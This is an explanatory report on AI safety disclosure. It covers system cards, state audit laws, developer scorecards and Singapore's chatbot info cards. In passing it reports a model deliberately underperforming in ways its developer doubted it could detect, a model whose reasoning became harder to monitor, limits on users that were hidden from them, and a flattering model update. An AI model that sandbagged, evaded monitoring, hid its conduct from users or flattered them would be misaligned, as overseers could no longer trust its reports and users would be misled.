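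With Illinois' audits, more of the information should be verified, but National Law Review describes them as audits of whether a developer complies with its own framework. If a developer promises two weeks of testing and does two weeks, it passes, even if its rival does three months. A developer worried about failing could make its promises easier to keep. Customers still need someone else to judge whether the promises are adequate.

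In California, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required audits, but the governor vetoed it and its successor left them out. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, expects audits to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register would help customers find out who had checked a claim, though it wouldn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor listed.

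It is too early to know how well these laws will work. Wiener said so in February 2026, when SB 53 was a month old. In November, Ziosi listed basic decisions that California still had to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

### Readers who act for others

A safety document can affect a market even if hardly anyone reads it. For example, a million people might learn what a card says from one journalist's article. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more broadly that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' checks could turn AI risks into financial costs for developers, provided that disclosures are standardised.

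Journalists quickly repeated OpenAI's "Critical" label. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported it to people who run technology in colleges, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported it to phone users. The label is short and alarming, so it spreads easily, but it is also easy to misunderstand. Android Central called it a "threat level", although OpenAI was describing what Astra could do without safeguards. That is a poor measure of the danger of using Astra for everyday tasks such as writing an email.

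Specialists can find less obvious information. A day after Astra's release, Patience (2026) told an analyst firm's clients in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The blogger thezvi compares developers' cards, and in *GPT 5.5* he called an earlier OpenAI card "stingy" next to Anthropic's.

Readers also noticed a strange passage in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic was making the model less effective for people developing rival AI models, and wrote that these limits "will not be visible to the user". Someone quoted the passage on the technology forum Hacker News within an hour of the card being posted there. Anthropic later changed the safeguard so that such requests went to a different model, and updated the card. It may have been responding to complaints, but there is no reason listed in the card's record of changes.

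Corporate and public buyers have more power than journalists because they can refuse to sign a contract. An organisation that buys 10,000 subscriptions at $20 a month spends $2.4 million a year, so paying someone to read two system cards costs almost nothing by comparison. In National Law Review, lawyers who advise such buyers expect the Illinois law to change contracts with AI suppliers and buyers' checks before signing. Their prediction is not yet evidence that anyone has bought a different product.

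The clearest case of a big buyer acting on a developer's safety rules is the Pentagon dispute, in which Anthropic lost government business because of its limits on military use. This was not the outcome advocates of disclosure hoped for. Procurement officers can reward caution, but they can also punish it when it conflicts with what their organisation wants.

Insurers could give buyers who know nothing about AI safety a financial reason to choose safer products. Suppose an insurer thinks that a bank has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing $10 million through one developer's chatbot, and a 1 per cent chance with another's. The expected annual losses are $200,000 and $100,000. If premiums reflected this difference, the bank could save about $100,000 a year by choosing the safer chatbot, without anyone there needing to read a system card.

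To set such premiums, the insurer needs to know which test results predict losses. Car insurers have decades of claims, and Kahane could compare crash-test scores with deaths on real roads. A system card gives an AI insurer a virology score and a refusal rate, but the insurer can't use either to estimate how often a bank's chatbot will leak customers' data. It might learn more by testing the bank's own system. So far, there is little public evidence that a good system card has lowered anyone's premium.

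Investors have a similar interest, since a scandal or lawsuit could reduce the value of their shares. The fall in share prices after Apple introduced privacy labels suggests that investors sometimes react to disclosure aimed at customers. They may read a frontier developer's documents more closely once it sells shares to the public, because misleading investors carries its own legal penalties. But investors want to know what will hurt the company, so harm to other people matters to them only if the company is likely to pay for it.

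### Paperwork and candour

Disclosure rules could encourage developers to write impressive documents without doing more for safety, because publishing a longer framework costs less than delaying a model. The rules could also make developers less candid, because journalists can report an admission and opponents can use it as evidence in court. A lawyer reviewing the Astra card would have had good reason to delete the sentence in which OpenAI doubted that it could reliably catch the model underperforming on purpose.

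Anthropic now has two safety frameworks. The Frontier Compliance Framework is its official framework for California and the EU, while the older Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and describes what the company considers best practice. Having two documents gives a developer a reason to put its firm promises in the one that regulators can't enforce, though Anthropic may separate them simply because the laws differ from its own views.

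So far the laws haven't stopped developers from admitting unwelcome facts. OpenAI published its doubts about monitoring Astra eight months after SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in the same week. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced in August, about a month before Astra's release, that the company couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. That announcement is weaker evidence of candour than the doubts about monitoring, which wouldn't help sell Astra, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises how capable it is.

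One way to protect candour is to send different information to different readers. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should report safety-critical information to government, other developers and civil society. A developer can tell a regulator about a near miss in confidence, without creating bad publicity that its competitors could use. SB 53's good-faith exception should also help, since it protects developers that make honest mistakes about poorly understood risks.

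However, confidentiality limits what customers can learn. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services has to produce a yearly report on serious incidents, with the developers' names removed. Someone choosing between two chatbots could learn how many incidents there were, but not which company caused them.

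## Scorecards that grade AI developers

A customer who won't read a system card may still look at a grade. Raters, another kind of intermediary, give each company a letter or number based on what it publishes and sometimes on how its products behave. A company can have excellent documents and a dangerous product, so customers need to know whether the rater graded the documents or the product.

### The AI Safety Index

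The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published this fourth edition in July.

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from the companies' own documents, test results, news reports and a survey that asks companies about topics such as outside testing and the protection of whistleblowers (employees who report dangers). Seven unpaid experts on AI and its governance then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know about, and each expert decides how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the grades to points (4 for an A, 3 for a B, 2 for a C and 1 for a D), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domains.

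The table gives the overall grades from the last two editions, with three of the six domain grades from summer 2026.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− |
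| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The overall grade combines documents, practices, product behaviour and outcomes. The safety frameworks domain covers documents, and the risk assessment domain covers practices, such as whether outsiders tested a model before release. The current harms domain covers product behaviour and outcomes. Four of its nine indicators are results from standard safety tests, and another is the company's record of serious incidents. Grading companies on incidents may be unfair to those with popular products. The reviewers cited lawsuits over self-harm and deaths involving OpenAI's and Google's products, which have far more users than Mistral's.

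A company can score badly on its safety practices and much better on how its products behave. Alibaba and Z.ai got an F for risk assessment because the reviewers found little evidence that they test for dangerous capabilities. But both got a C− for current harms, well above Meta's D−. A buyer who cared only about how a product behaves today would rank these three companies differently from the index.

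Some findings concern practices that no customer could observe. None of the nine companies had run controlled experiments on how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. The companies did worst on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and none of them got more than a D+ in it.

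The Future of Life Institute can't check most of what companies report, and assumes that their official statements are true. This means that much of the evidence behind its grades comes from the companies themselves. It also can't assess practices that companies keep secret, such as how much they spend on protecting their models from theft.

### Grades for documents

Researchers at Stanford and other universities grade companies on disclosure alone. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. Each developer could earn one point on each of 100 indicators, of which 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use.

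Many of the indicators have little to do with safety. A developer can earn a point by disclosing how much water it used to train a model, or how it pays the people who produce training data. Other indicators are closer to what a cautious buyer would want to know, such as whether the developer tested for risks before release and named the outsiders who helped. Developers earn these points for disclosure too, so one that published alarming results could outscore one that kept good results private.

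Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers used AI agents to help gather information and checked the agents' findings by hand. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, and a promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing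 them, reducing them, and governance (who makes the decisions and who checks them).

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. The median was 18. These scores look dismal partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision from any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. (SaferAI has since updated its ratings, and Anthropic has replaced the framework it was graded on.)

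SaferAI used to count other documents, such as system cards, but dropped them because some companies publish far more than others. Its scores therefore measure only what a company has promised. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises and break them, and underrate careful ones that write little down. A company could also raise its score by changing "may" to "will", much as carmakers could earn a good rating by strengthening only the side of the car that testers hit.

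### Ratings of products for families

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for parents, also rates AI products. Product ratings are more useful to parents than grades for developers. The same company may offer one chatbot with strong protections for teenagers and another with hardly any, and a company-wide grade would not show the difference.

However, a product rating can reveal little about how a developer handles dangers that families never encounter, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. It can also go out of date whenever the developer changes the model. A parent choosing a homework helper might reasonably accept both limitations, but a government department choosing a long-term supplier would need to know more about the company.

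### Where the rankings disagree

Five companies appear in all three of the scorecards that rate developers.

| Company | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Wan and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 34% | Middle group |
| OpenAI | C | 33% | Middle group |
| Google | C | 20% | Middle group |
| Meta | D+ | 21% | Middle group |
| xAI | F | 16% | 14 out of 100 |

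(The middle group has seven companies, with an average score of 36 out of 100.)

Google is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index but slightly behind it in SaferAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained firmer commitments about working out how harms could happen and monitoring models after release, while Google's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The AI Safety Index also gives credit for safety research and for reports on individual models. Customers could therefore rank the two companies differently depending on whether they want to know what a company has promised or what it has done.

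DeepSeek fails the AI Safety Index, with an F in four of the six domains, and Meta gets a D+. But both are in the middle group for transparency. DeepSeek lets anyone download its model, which earns it a point for openness even though downloading the model lets people remove its safeguards.

Another difficulty is that the scorecards cover different companies. IBM discloses more than any other company in the transparency index, but neither of the other two scorecards covers it. A customer who saw only the AI Safety Index could easily assume that its nine companies were the only ones worth considering.

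All three raters put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did, and more. The raters' agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate investigations would be, because all three rely heavily on the same public documents, and the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks.

### How weights can change the winner

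Suppose developer A scores 90 for its documents and 50 in tests of its product, while B scores 60 and 75. If documents and tests count equally, A leads by 70 to 67.5. If tests count for 60 per cent of the total, B leads by 69 to 66. B takes the lead once tests count for more than about 55 per cent. A rater could choose either the equal or the 60 per cent weighting in good faith.

The same thing could happen at the top of SaferAI's ranking. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identifying risks (32 per cent to 26) and analysing them (28 to 21). Anthropic is slightly ahead on reducing risks (41 to 38) and far ahead on governance (49 to 35). Each category counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic leads by one point. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent, and the other three categories shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

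Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and the score for every criterion, so readers who disagree can redo the calculation. Readers of the AI Safety Index can do this only at the level of the six domains, because reviewers choose their own weights within each domain and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in summer 2026 with a score of 2.28, 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If four reviewers had graded each domain, two of them could have kept OpenAI at C+ by each raising one grade by a single step. The institute also describes OpenAI's result as a C+ in one place in its text, although its table gives a C. Customers should therefore not read much into the drop. The gap between OpenAI and xAI is much too large to come from such small differences in grading.

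### Whether grades change developers

The Future of Life Institute wants its index to create reputational pressure on companies. The best evidence that a scorecard can do this comes from the transparency index. The first edition, in 2023, used only information that was already public, and the average score was 37. For the second, the researchers asked developers to submit reports. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), 14 of the 19 developers they contacted did so, then discussed their first scores with the researchers by email and in meetings. The average rose to 58.

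Much of this rise came from information that companies had never published before, which covered 16.6 of the 100 indicators on average. So many developers probably wouldn't have released it in the same few months if the researchers hadn't asked. Some of it was easy to disclose, such as a statement that a company used no human labour to create its training data. But several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

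After improving, the average score fell to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also scored some new companies, so the averages exaggerate the decline. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not for its 2025 model. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

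Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's own priorities because industry-wide incentives are weak. But five large developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all rank in the middle, which suggests a slightly different pattern. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. If so, a scorecard can shame the lowest-scoring companies into doing a bit more, but it won't make the largest ones compete for the top score.

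The AI Safety Index has a shorter record. In the first edition in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. Three of those companies now have at least a C, and Meta has a D+. The companies may have improved, but the institute has also revised its indicators, and California and the EU have started to require some of what it grades.

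Whistleblowing policies show how hard it is to tell whether the index changes what companies do. *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, reports that OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published such a policy in summer 2025. By summer 2026, Anthropic had published one too. The index may have encouraged it, but California's law protecting AI whistleblowers took effect between those dates. Anthropic has not publicly linked the policy to its grade, and there is no clear case of any company adopting a safety policy because of a low grade.

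Companies have become more willing to answer the institute's questions. A record five took part in the survey for the previous edition, according to the institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). Five also took part in 2026, but xAI stopped responding, and its grade fell from D to F. The lower grade could partly reflect the missing answers, although the reviewers also criticised xAI's products and found no sign of a substantial safety team.

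Several companies weakened their promises while the index was grading them, which is the strongest evidence against its influence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The reviewers were especially critical of Anthropic, which had made its pledge depend on what its competitors do. But Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework and kept its C+ overall. A company deciding whether to weaken a promise could conclude that doing so would barely lower its grade.

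### How the grades reach customers

Customers were among the intended readers of these scorecards from the beginning. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argued that transparency would help customers understand a model's limitations and seek compensation for harm. The Future of Life Institute also wants the public to be able to tell real safety measures from empty commitments.

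Most people who hear about a grade probably hear about it from the news, and news reports can get it wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, which reproduces a story by the news agency AFP, puts DeepSeek fifth in the AI Safety Index and Z.ai eighth. The institute had ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, so the article would mislead a reader choosing between the two companies.

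Readers may also mistake the grade for a product test. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model works in use. This is sensible advice for a bank choosing a support chatbot, for example, because a company's grade depends partly on its whistleblowing policy and its position on new laws.

News coverage lets customers notice the grades, but it doesn't show that anyone has switched products because of them. Anthropic's downloads jumped in March 2026, but the jump followed the Pentagon dispute, and the company already had the top grade well before then. For a better test, researchers could use daily app data to check whether downloads of a company's chatbot rise or fall in the week after a new edition of a scorecard, compared with rivals whose grades didn't change. They would need several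 editions, because a new model or an advertising campaign could easily explain one week's figures.

Business customers may have had more influence. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were considerably more transparent than those selling to consumers, and the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses. Business buyers ask more questions before signing, so their suppliers may already have answers to publish. However, those suppliers also differ in other ways, and they could be responding to contract negotiations even if none of their customers have read the index.

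Grades could also affect companies through people who aren't customers. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. AI developers compete intensely for talented researchers, and a researcher choosing between two job offers has more reason to read a detailed scorecard than someone choosing a chatbot.

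### Objections and replies

Mistral told AFP that the AI Safety Index isn't suited to its way of developing AI. The company makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" but that the company hadn't answered the survey.

Mistral has a point, because a developer can't monitor a model that runs on somebody else's computer, so some of the usual safeguards don't apply. But a buyer may still want to know that a model lacks those safeguards. Mistral is also among the lowest scorers in the transparency index, even though several of its indicators favour open developers, so Mistral's business model can't explain all of its poor results.

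Chinese companies could make a similar complaint. Their government imposes binding rules, so they have less reason to publish the kind of voluntary commitments common in the US. The Future of Life Institute tries to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, but it still recommends that the Chinese companies publish full safety frameworks.

Critics can also object that the grades depend on opinion. The reviewers disagreed about companies with no published whistleblowing record. Some thought there was nothing to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation either. The institute admits that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent, but it values their judgment about what matters most. Without giving this up, it could publish the range of grades each company received, leaving out the reviewers'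 names. Customers would then know whether a company got a C because most reviewers agreed on it or because some gave it a B and others a D.

SaferAI reduces the problem with detailed criteria, and at least three researchers examined its scores. Stelling and colleagues still accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 per cent. Their method is also more open to the objection that it rewards good writing. They reply that companies should publish their commitments because outsiders can't hold companies to commitments they haven't seen.

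One advantage of giving an F for missing evidence is that the rater makes a sceptical judgment for customers, who often aren't sceptical enough about silence for unravelling to work. The grade will sometimes be unfair to a careful company, but the company can correct it by publishing what it does.

Raters may also have their own causes and connections. The Future of Life Institute campaigns about the dangers of AI. One of its indicators records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be made safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models thoroughly. Another indicator gives companies credit for answering the institute's own survey.

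The institute replies that the grades come from independent experts, whom it chose for having no conflicts of interest. Some of them also campaign on AI, so they aren't neutral about the industry, but their opinions don't seem to decide the order of the top companies. A campaigner's views would probably matter most in the existential safety domain. Without it, the other five letter grades average about 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI and 2.1 for Google DeepMind, so the order stays the same.

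A more ordinary problem is that some graders have ties to the companies they grade. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of the 12. Kevin Klyman, who worked on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. Both papers disclose these ties. Wan and colleagues add that they finished the scores before Klyman moved and that a colleague reviewed his work.

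Even an accurate ranking can mislead people about the company that comes first. Krishan (2026) points out in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led the index while facing questions about whether the US military had used its technology in a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The reviewers had criticised the company's military work, but its better grades in other areas outweighed this in the average. One reviewer also warned that developers could advertise their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The letter grade offers some protection against this, because a C+ is harder to advertise than first place out of nine.

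## Singapore's information card for chatbots, and what a comparable safety figure would need

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is unlikely to look up its developer's safety grade first. Singapore's government wants people to find safety information inside the chatbot instead. On 20 July 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published voluntary guidelines that ask organisations to give each of their chatbots an "info card" that states essential facts about it in plain language.

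In *Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Data Festival* (2026), Singapore's digital minister compared the card to a medicine label. Patients can read what the medicine is for, how much to take and which side effects to watch for without reading the science behind it. IMDA calls the guidelines "amongst the first of its kind in the world", according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity*.

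### What goes on the card

IMDA interviewed chatbot users in Singapore and settled on four questions that every card should answer:

1. What can the chatbot be used for, and what can't it do?
2. How reliable and safe is it?
3. What happens to users' data?
4. How can users report a problem?

To meet the minimum, a card must answer each question with at least one substantive statement, which IMDA defines as a concrete, specific statement that users can act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify its answers before making important decisions would count, but "We take safety seriously" would not.

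IMDA also asks for a short safety statement, with a link to the card, when someone first uses the chatbot. After that, users should be able to reach the card easily, for example through an information icon. The language should suit a reader with a secondary school education.

An annex suggests that organisations also describe, for each risk, their safeguards, how they know the safeguards work, what risk remains and what precautions users should take. The relevant risks depend on the product. Emotional dependence, for example, matters more for a companion chatbot than for an airline's support chatbot. Organisations can describe their testing as evidence that the safeguards work, and IMDA doesn't require numerical scores.

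The guidelines include a sample card for TalkPAL, a fictional general-purpose chatbot that is open to younger users. The card covers what TalkPAL does, prohibited uses, safety, data and how to report problems. The safety part deals separately with harmful content, younger users, high-risk questions and healthy use. Organisations don't have to copy this format.

A card should be ready by the time the public can use the chatbot, even in a trial version. Organisations should update it within a reasonable time if a change meaningfully affects users, such as a switch to a different model or much weaker filters. Otherwise, IMDA suggests a review about once a year. It also encourages organisations to show the last revision date and the chatbot's version on the card.

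Minor model upgrades may not require a new card. That is sensible, but an organisation can't always tell in advance which upgrades are minor, as OpenAI found with its overly flattering GPT-4o update.

The card could still help people use a chatbot more safely. IMDA cites a man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide in 2025 after consulting a chatbot about his diet, and ended up in hospital. He might have checked with a doctor if he had seen a clear warning about medical advice.

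### Why the card is voluntary and covers applications

IMDA leaves most decisions to deployers, the organisations that offer a chatbot to the public. It argues that they know their products and users best, and that risks vary too much for one safety threshold to suit every chatbot. Teo said the government would refine the scheme with industry as practices matured.

In June, before the launch, Goh (2026) reported in *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps* that the government planned to make the card voluntary at first and to work with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. Singapore chairs ASEAN in 2027. A shared format would save companies from writing a different card for each country.

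The guidelines cover applications rather than the underlying models because most people encounter AI through applications. Governments and companies had already put a lot of work into disclosure about models. IMDA began with chatbots because of their wide use and concerns about privacy, children and mentally vulnerable users, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

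This makes sense for a bank's support chatbot. The bank's customers may not know which company trained the model, and they will complain to the bank if the chatbot gives them bad information. However, the guidelines don't cover chatbots that only an organisation's own staff use, so an employee whose firm permits only one chatbot might never see a card for it.

In September, Cassandra Lee, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would make disclosure compulsory for sensitive uses such as healthcare. MDDI (2026), the digital ministry, replied that the guidelines were a "voluntary baseline". It said it would also consider how organisations deploy the technology, what harm might result and how well existing measures work. It didn't rule out a requirement. Singapore already requires home routers to meet the lowest level of its security label.

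### Who plans to use the guidelines

IMDA named several organisations that intend to refer to the guidelines, including Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, Singapore Airlines and the health technology agency Synapxe. CNA's *Singapore launches 'nutrition label' guidelines for GenAI chatbots* reports that these organisations, along with the National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board, plan to do so over the next six to 12 months.

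The Straits Times reported that the companies would roll out their own cards within 12 months, but their public statements are less definite. In IMDA's *Annex* of quotations, DBS, Google, Meta, OCBC and Singapore Airlines welcome the guidelines or express support for transparency, but none promises a card by a particular date. Teo was a little more specific about Google, saying it would bring together key information about its Gemini app.

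OpenAI is one of roughly 50 organisations that IMDA thanks for feedback, but IMDA did not name it among those planning to use the guidelines. Anthropic is on neither list. The guidelines mention ChatGPT and Claude as examples of general-purpose chatbots, so they would cover cards for both.

Some organisations already disclose part of what IMDA asks for. DBS's two chatbots make clear that they use generative AI and offer users a human operator, according to Tabla's *AI-Specific Notifications Mandatory for Firms Using Personal Data to Train AI models* (2026).

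The closest public example of a card is SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)*, an information sheet for the government's own chatbot, though it isn't described as an info card and may be older than the guidelines. It says the chatbot summarises official websites, can't decide whether someone is eligible for support, and may translate official terms imperfectly. It also asks users not to share sensitive information in the chat, but doesn't explain what happens to information they do share.

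### Whether customers could compare two cards

IMDA wants a consistent format to help users compare applications. Law firms have repeated this aim to their clients. Baker McKenzie lists it among the guidelines' three objectives, and Rajah & Tann's *IMDA Issues Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots* says the format should help customers compare products efficiently. But IMDA standardises only the questions, not the answers. Here are two invented cards that would probably meet the minimum.

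| Question | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Not for medical diagnosis | Only for people aged 13 or over |
| Safety | Makes factual errors, so check important answers | Blocks instructions for self-harm |
| Data | Users can delete conversations | The company doesn't share conversations with advertisers |
| Problems | Users can report any answer with a button | Staff reply to complaints within five days |

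A parent couldn't tell from these cards which chatbot is safer for a teenager, because each company chose a different fact to disclose. B makes factual errors too, and A may block the same instructions as B. Either company could also have left out whatever was least flattering.

IMDA's own example of a substantive statement, a warning that the chatbot can make factual errors, has a similar weakness. Every current chatbot can make such errors, so every company could print the warning. Users would learn to check important answers, but they couldn't use the warning to choose a chatbot.

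Cards could be more useful for comparing privacy, because many questions about data have a yes or no answer, such as whether a company trains its models on users' conversations and whether it lets users opt out. IMDA could ask every company the same ten such questions without measuring anything. The people it interviewed often raised concerns about data, so they might well read the answers.

The guidelines don't require anyone outside the company to check the card, whereas a device needs a laboratory's approval to reach the upper levels of Singapore's security label. IMDA hopes that the public will hold companies to their published commitments. But that is easier when a company promises little, and customers can't check most promises about safeguards.

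The comparison with medicine therefore slightly overstates how much users can rely on the chatbot card. A patient can rely on a short label partly because a regulator has already examined the medicine and approved it for sale, which no regulator has done for most chatbots.

The card also doesn't cover much of what a developer does to make its models safe. A company that builds its chatbot on someone else's model doesn't have to vouch for the developer's internal safety testing. IMDA suggests naming the model, which would at least let a journalist look up its system card. Companies such as OpenAI and Google run chatbots on their own models, so they could describe their testing, but the minimum doesn't require them to disclose how long they tested or what result would have delayed the release.

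### The case against disclosure

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure is one of the most common forms of regulation and one of the least successful. It can be useless if lawmakers choose the wrong information, if companies don't supply it properly, or if customers don't read it, understand it and use it well.

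Ben-Shahar and Schneider put much of the blame on the amount of information people receive. A single disclosure may be too long, and even short ones add up. Someone who uses 60 apps and websites and reads a card for each for five minutes a year would spend five hours on cards, before looking at any contracts, food labels or medical forms.

They also doubt that plain language solves the problem, because a complicated choice is still complicated when described simply. Disclosure can also do harm if lawmakers adopt it in place of a measure that would work better. Singapore's card is voluntary, so it isn't the kind of rule they criticise, but its readers have no more time than anyone else.

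Their argument goes too far if it means that customers never respond, since restaurants with an A in the window earned more and apps lost downloads after Apple's privacy labels appeared. It is more persuasive as a warning about how customers handle unfamiliar information that takes several minutes of thought, which describes a chatbot card fairly well.

Academics in Singapore raised similar concerns before the guidelines came out. In CNA's *AI 'nutrition labels' could boost transparency but risk becoming box-ticking exercise*, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that a badly designed label would burden responsible developers while everyone else ignored it. Bo An of Nanyang Technological University expected most users to ignore labels that were too vague or too long. Both wanted minimum standards for what companies disclose.

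One response is to put a short summary first and let interested readers click for more. Motorola Solutions, which makes safety and security equipment, has done this with its AI labels since 2025, and IMDA recommends it too. But most people will read only the summary, and a company that can choose what goes in it will tend to pick the facts that make it look best.

A grade is even easier to read, because diners don't have to know refrigeration rules to prefer a restaurant with an A to one with a C. But someone has to measure safety before grading it, and the card includes no measurement.

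Customers can also benefit from cards they never read. A consumer magazine could collect 30 cards, put the answers in one table and recommend three chatbots. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection is much weaker here, because the magazine pays people to read the cards. The work would be easier if companies published their answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, but IMDA lets each company use a web page, a document or a pop-up.

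### Experiments on trust labels

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested how people react to labels that certify an AI system as trustworthy. The study interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302, using an existing Swiss label for digital services. The label increased people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, and the effect was stronger when the AI was making decisions with serious consequences.

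The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection more than worries about how well the AI performed. This is a problem for a safety label because the accuracy of medical answers is part of performance.

Wischnewski and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *In Seal We Trust?* Seals generally had no effect on participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that somebody had verified the system, but understood those seals least. A company that writes its own card may therefore gain less trust than one whose card has a respected institution behind it.

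Chesterman describes the goal as "better calibrated trust", meaning that people should trust a system as much as it deserves. If a label makes people trust a dangerous chatbot as much as a safe one, they may be worse off than with no label.

A better experiment would therefore use several chatbots whose safety the researchers had already measured. Some participants would see accurate cards and others no cards, and everyone would choose a chatbot for a task such as asking about medicines. The cards would be working if the participants who saw them chose the safer chatbots more often. Researchers could run the experiment with cards that meet only IMDA's minimum, and again with cards that include a comparable safety figure, to find out whether the figure improves people's choices enough to justify the effort of providing it.

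### How many conversations a fair comparison takes

A simple comparable safety figure could be the share of conversations in which a chatbot gives a harmful answer. Testers would test every chatbot with the same conversations, grade the answers and publish the rate.

Suppose chatbot A gives a harmful answer in 0.1 per cent of conversations and chatbot B in 0.2 per cent. If each has ten million conversations a day, A gives 10,000 harmful answers and B gives 20,000. But harmful answers are so rare that a small test could easily miss the difference, or even rank the chatbots in the wrong order.

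The number of conversations needed for each chatbot is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

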